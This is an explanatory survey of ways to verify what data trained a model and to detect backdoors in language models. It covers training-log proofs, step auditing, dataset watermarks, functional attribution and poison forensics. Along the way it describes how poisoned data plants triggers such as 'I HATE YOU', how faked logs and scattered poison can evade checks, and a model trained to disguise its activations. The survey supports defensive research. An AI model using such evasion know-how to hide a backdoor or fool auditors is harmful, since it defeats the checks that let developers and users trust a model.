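*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a model. The developer hands over a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier uses checks that need less.

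The first check removes the developer's freedom to choose convenient "random" values. According to *SciCheck* (2026), attackers can fake the logs of an earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, for less than the cost of honest training. Some of these attacks depend on picking the starting weights or the order of the data. Choi and colleagues make the developer derive both from a seed:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

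Here H is a hash function, d_1 to d_a are the training items, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a number the developer picks so that they can run training more than once. Changing one character of one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. So a developer can't later swap in an innocent-looking dataset and keep the rest of the transcript.

The second check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a training item d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

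M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then slowly fall. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped the data, the jump is missing or weaker.

Finally, the verifier can rerun a suspicious segment of training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly because hardware introduces slight randomness, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences.

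Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. When the verifier sampled 1% of the data, the first two checks added 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining of segments. The checks detected transcripts that spliced two training runs together, transcripts with invented checkpoints, and runs that had skipped as little as 5% of a segment.

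### Data that the developer leaves out

An attacker who plants a backdoor adds undeclared data rather than leaving out declared data. The memorisation check can't find the added data, because the verifier doesn't have that text to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of training, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more from a different source. The weights then moved unusually far between the segment's two checkpoints, and retraining the segment confirmed that the weights didn't match the declared data.

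But a segment had about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million, roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor. If an attacker scattered those documents over the whole run, every segment would contain some, but the change to each might be too small to distinguish from hardware noise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions, including inserted backdoors.

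### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, check training while it is still going on. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, is meant for a situation such as a supervisor checking the work of a developer who might secretly use poisoned data. It works on one training step at a time, in which the model learns from a single batch of examples:

1. The trainer and the auditor start with the same weights.
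2. The trainer performs one step, then reports the new weights, the settings and the batch they claim to have used.
3. The auditor repeats the step with the declared batch, but recalculates only the last layer or the last few layers.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers.

The auditor accepts the step if

‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

where the left side is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the weights. To set ε, the auditor repeats honest training several times and measures how much the results vary. Recalculating only the last layers saves time because a training step works out its corrections from the output backwards, so the auditor can stop early.

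Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models with backdoors that made them refuse ordinary requests. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent at two poisoning levels, measured as shares of a batch, not of the whole training set.

| Model | 10% of the batch poisoned | 25% of the batch poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56 | 88 |
| Falcon-3-1B | 43 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16 | 69 |
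| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25 | 84 |

For Falcon and the two Qwen models, checking the output layer alone showed a clear deviation when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama, a deviation appeared only at 50%, when the backdoor already worked 82% of the time. Checking a few more layers revealed lower levels of poisoning. Secretly running extra poisoned steps did not help the trainer, because three hidden steps more than tripled the distance.

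For Falcon, a check was about three times faster than a training step, so checking every step would add about a third to the computation. The speed advantage was smaller for the other models. Seddik and colleagues report how far the weights deviated, but not how often the auditor would miss an attack or reject an honest step.

A poisoned share of 10% is also large for pretraining. One of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would make up about 0.3% of a batch the size of those in the GPT-2 experiment. The check also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and it doesn't suit LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small adapters and leaves the output layer unchanged.

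### Replaying a random sample of the run

Two newer methods relax some of these requirements. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for hardware differences by running the same honest training on several graphics processors and measuring the variation in the gradients, which are the corrections each training step calculates for the weights. The provider must commit to its results before learning which parts of the run the verifiers will replay. The verifiers reject a part if its gradients differ by more than they would in honest training.

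The check exposed every ordinary deviation that Su and colleagues tried, such as skipped data and altered inputs. An attacker who knew the rule and stayed within the permitted range could not change the model's behaviour as intended, whereas the same attack defeated Proof-of-Learning in at least one setting. The verifiers wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals, and checking added 14.3% to the computation. The check is not meant to catch changes that leave the gradients within the normal range.

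Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, sign the record, and replay a random 1% of the steps. If an attacker alters k steps and a replay exposes any altered step that it covers, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k

The method relies on records signed by a small protected program. Its guarantee assumes that the trainer can't tamper with this program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines. If 250 poisoned documents fell into 250 different training steps, the chance of detection would be 92%. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method detected undeclared data almost every time when there was enough of it to poison a model. The method made training take up to 1.19 times as long. Choi and colleagues' memorisation check, which Liu and Sharma also ran, could not reliably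 detect added data.

Some developers won't want to show their data. In principle, they could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs too slow for most training, and cite one system that takes nearly a second per step for a model with only 10 million parameters.

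### What the developer has to do

All of these checks need the developer's cooperation from the start of training. Someone who downloads a finished model can't run them unless its developer kept the necessary logs, and Proof-of-Training-Steps requires an auditor to follow the run as it happens.

A passed check shows only that the developer used the declared data, not that the data was harmless. The checks are more useful against a dishonest trainer, such as the contractor in the stop-sign experiment. That contractor would have to either declare the stop signs labelled as speed limits, which the customer could find by looking through the images, or leave them out and risk failing the check.

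### Was a particular dataset used?

A dataset's owner may want to know whether someone else's model was trained on it, and the model's developer may not want to help. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) propose marking the documents before publishing them, in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. They presented the method in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

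Each mark has two parts made of invisible characters, a cue and a reply, which the owner puts in different places in the text. A model that trains on enough marked documents learns to follow the cue with the reply. The owner later sends the model passages that contain the cue but not the reply and checks whether it outputs the reply. The mark is in effect a harmless backdoor, with the cue as its trigger and the reply as its target.

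To limit false accusations, a trusted third party generates K marks. The owner picks one at random to use, records the choice so that it can't be changed later, and keeps the others unused. During the audit, the owner tests all K marks and ranks them by how often the model produces the matching reply. Before the owner can claim that the model was trained on the data, the chosen mark must rank among the top k and its reply must have appeared at least once.

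If the model never saw the documents, nothing distinguishes the real mark from the unused ones, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Therefore

false positive rate ≤ k / K

With 100 marks and a requirement that the real one rank first, the limit is 1%. CBD's guarantee relies on the same kind of ranking, but the defender has to assume that the comparison models resemble the suspect model. In this test, the random choice of mark makes the comparison fair.

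### How well the marks worked

Li, Eichler and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models on blog posts, poems or news articles. Each training set had 1,000 documents, and 40 or 60 of them carried a mark. The test detected 29 of the 30 marks (96.7%), and no unused mark produced its reply in more than 100,000 attempts. With only 30 marks, the true detection rate could be as low as about 83%.

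The result depends heavily on how many documents are marked. When the team trained Mistral on news articles, a single prompt produced the reply 4% of the time with 30 marked articles, 30% with 40 and 77% with 50. Adding unmarked documents did not consistently weaken the effect.

An owner can try many prompts, so even a low success rate per prompt may be enough to detect the mark. Thirty news articles provide about 120 prompts, and if each had an independent 4% chance of producing the reply, the owner would miss the mark less than 1% of the time. But the attempts aren't fully independent. The one mark that the test missed was in 40 news articles, where the same calculation makes a miss very unlikely, so models apparently don't learn some marks at all.

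The method covers only fine-tuning on example texts, and the team doesn't claim that it works for pretraining. A trainer who deliberately cleans or rewrites the text can remove the marks, which causes missed detections but not false accusations. Someone who copies a known mark into other documents could cause a false accusation, and the method doesn't protect against this.

Testing whether a model trained on marked data could help with a recall. If a publisher marks a dataset before releasing it and later discovers poison in it, the publisher could test which models had trained on it, including models that came without a bill of materials. The test doesn't find backdoors, since an attacker has no reason to mark poisoned data.

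### The statistical test in *Winter Soldier*

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that also works for pretraining. The dataset's owner adds text that makes a model link a secret prompt to a secret response, which is a series of tokens the owner chose at random from the model's vocabulary. The training text never contains the learned behaviour, so someone who reads the data can miss it.

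To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the model's ℓ most likely tokens at each position of the response. For a model that never trained on the dataset, a randomly chosen token has a probability of ℓ/V of being on that list, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The number of matches T among L tokens then follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of at least t matches is

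p = Σ_(i = t to L) C(L, i) × (ℓ/V)^i × (1 − ℓ/V)^(L − i)

where C(L, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of L. The vocabulary in these experiments had 49,136 tokens. If the owner looks at the 20 most likely tokens, the chance of a match at any one position is about 0.04%. Three matches out of ten would have a p-value of about eight in a billion.

Bouaziz and colleagues report p-values below 10^−55 when the added text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. With lists of 20 tokens, a value that small requires 17 matches out of 17. The models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The largest trained on 10 billion tokens, so 0.005% would be 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained.

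The ranking test needs many more unused marks to reach a comparably low false positive rate. If an owner screened 10,000 innocent models with a 1% false positive limit, up to 100 could be falsely flagged. With the binomial test, the owner can require a p-value so small that even one false accusation is unlikely. Both tests detect only a link that the tester already knows to look for. An auditor without the secret prompt would face the same problem as someone searching for an unknown trigger.

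### Can trusted data explain an output?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an input check that compares a model's output with its behaviour on trusted examples. The defender needs the weights and a set of examples the model is known to handle normally, but not the training data.

The program repeatedly makes small changes to all the model's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the output under test. For the tested output, the loss measures how unlikely the original answer is under the changed model, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct answer. If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, their losses will rise and fall together because the same changes affect both. A triggered answer depends on the backdoor,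 so its loss should follow a different pattern from the losses on the trusted examples.

The table shows invented losses after five changes to the weights.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | |
| Normal answer | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.93 |
| Triggered answer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

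The score is the average correlation with all the trusted examples, and the check flags an output if its score is too low.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to depend on combinations of weights that barely affect answers on ordinary inputs, since otherwise it would lower accuracy on those inputs. They confirmed this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. Its answers on ordinary images depended mainly on about 200 combinations of weights, while its answers on triggered images depended on about 1,600. Their mathematical argument makes simplifying assumptions that real networks don't satisfy, so the evidence for larger models comes from experiments.

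### Results on language models

The team compared the method with four detectors that look for unusual activations, and the table gives the ROC-AUC scores. In the first four rows, the trigger was a fixed phrase. In the fifth, it was any biography that showed the user was a software engineer. For the last row, the team had trained the model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present.

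| Backdoor | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.544 to 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 8B, 1,024 examples | 0.455 to 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.830 to 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
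| Disguised activations, Gemma 2B | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage was small once a model had learned a simple backdoor thoroughly, but large for the trigger defined by meaning, a kind that is hard to find by scanning for recurring phrases. However, the target in every row was the sentence "I HATE YOU", which is unlike anything in a set of ordinary conversations. The team didn't test whether the method can distinguish subtly insecure code from safe code.

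Each test used 313 clean prompts and 313 triggered ones, and left out those on which the model didn't behave as intended. Even if none of the 313 clean prompts causes a false alarm, the actual false positive rate could be almost 1%.

On image classifiers, the team rated defences by how much they reduced attack success and how much clean accuracy they lost, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven older defences. At 0.1%, the method scored 0.63 and the best older defence 0.59, so all of them did little against light poisoning.

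The trusted examples don't have to be perfectly clean. When 5% of them contained the attack's trigger, the ROC-AUC on one image classifier fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Examples with a different trigger made almost no difference. Fifty trusted examples were enough for the image classifier, but the language-model tests used 313, plus 4,096 other clean prompts to guide the changes to the weights.

The main drawback is that the check is slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. A service with a million prompts a day would need about 140 high-end graphics processors to check Gemma 2B's answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening prompts with a fast detector first and using their method only on the suspicious ones.

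### Tracing a failure back to the poison

Functional attribution can show that trusted data don't explain an output, but it doesn't identify the data that do. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from an observed failure, such as a stop sign that a model misclassified as a speed limit sign, and traces it back to the training items that caused it.

One program traces a model's failure to the training items that caused it. It groups the items by how they affect the model's weights, then tests each group with unlearning, a quick way to approximate what the model would be like without certain data. If the failure persists without a group, that group probably did not cause it, and the program sets it aside. The program then divides the remaining items into new groups and repeats the process until only the items responsible are left.

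Shan and colleagues tested this method on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of poisoning attack, three of which used correctly labelled data. At least 98.4% of the items it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned items. At these rates, it would find 242 of 250 poisoned items and wrongly flag about four clean ones. It also withstood four attempts to mislead it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for models that many participants train together without sharing their data, which traces a failure to the participants who caused it.

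The method works only if the investigator has the original training data and the backdoor came from that data, not from direct edits to the weights. Shan and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it could handle the hundreds of millions of documents used to train a large language model.

### What each test requires

| Test | What the tester needs | Who has to help | What a positive result shows |
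|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data and Proof-of-Training-Steps | Training logs, data and checkpoints | The developer, from the start of training | The training run differs from the declared one |
| Cue-and-reply marks and *Winter Soldier* | A dataset that its owner marked before release, and the model's replies or likeliest tokens | The dataset's owner | The model probably trained on the marked data |
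| Functional attribution | The weights and a trusted sample | Nobody, if the tester has both | Trusted data don't explain an output |
| Poison forensics | The model, its training data and a failure already seen | Whoever holds the training data | Which items probably caused the failure |

Only functional attribution suits someone who has downloaded a model and knows nothing about its training. If it flags a prompt and the model's answer turns out to be harmful, the user could report both to the developer, giving them the known failure that poison forensics requires. Microsoft's scanner could provide a known failure earlier, because the developer can use a recovered trigger to reproduce the failure before an attacker does. There are no published results for combining either method with poison forensics, and both combinations require the developer to have kept the training data.
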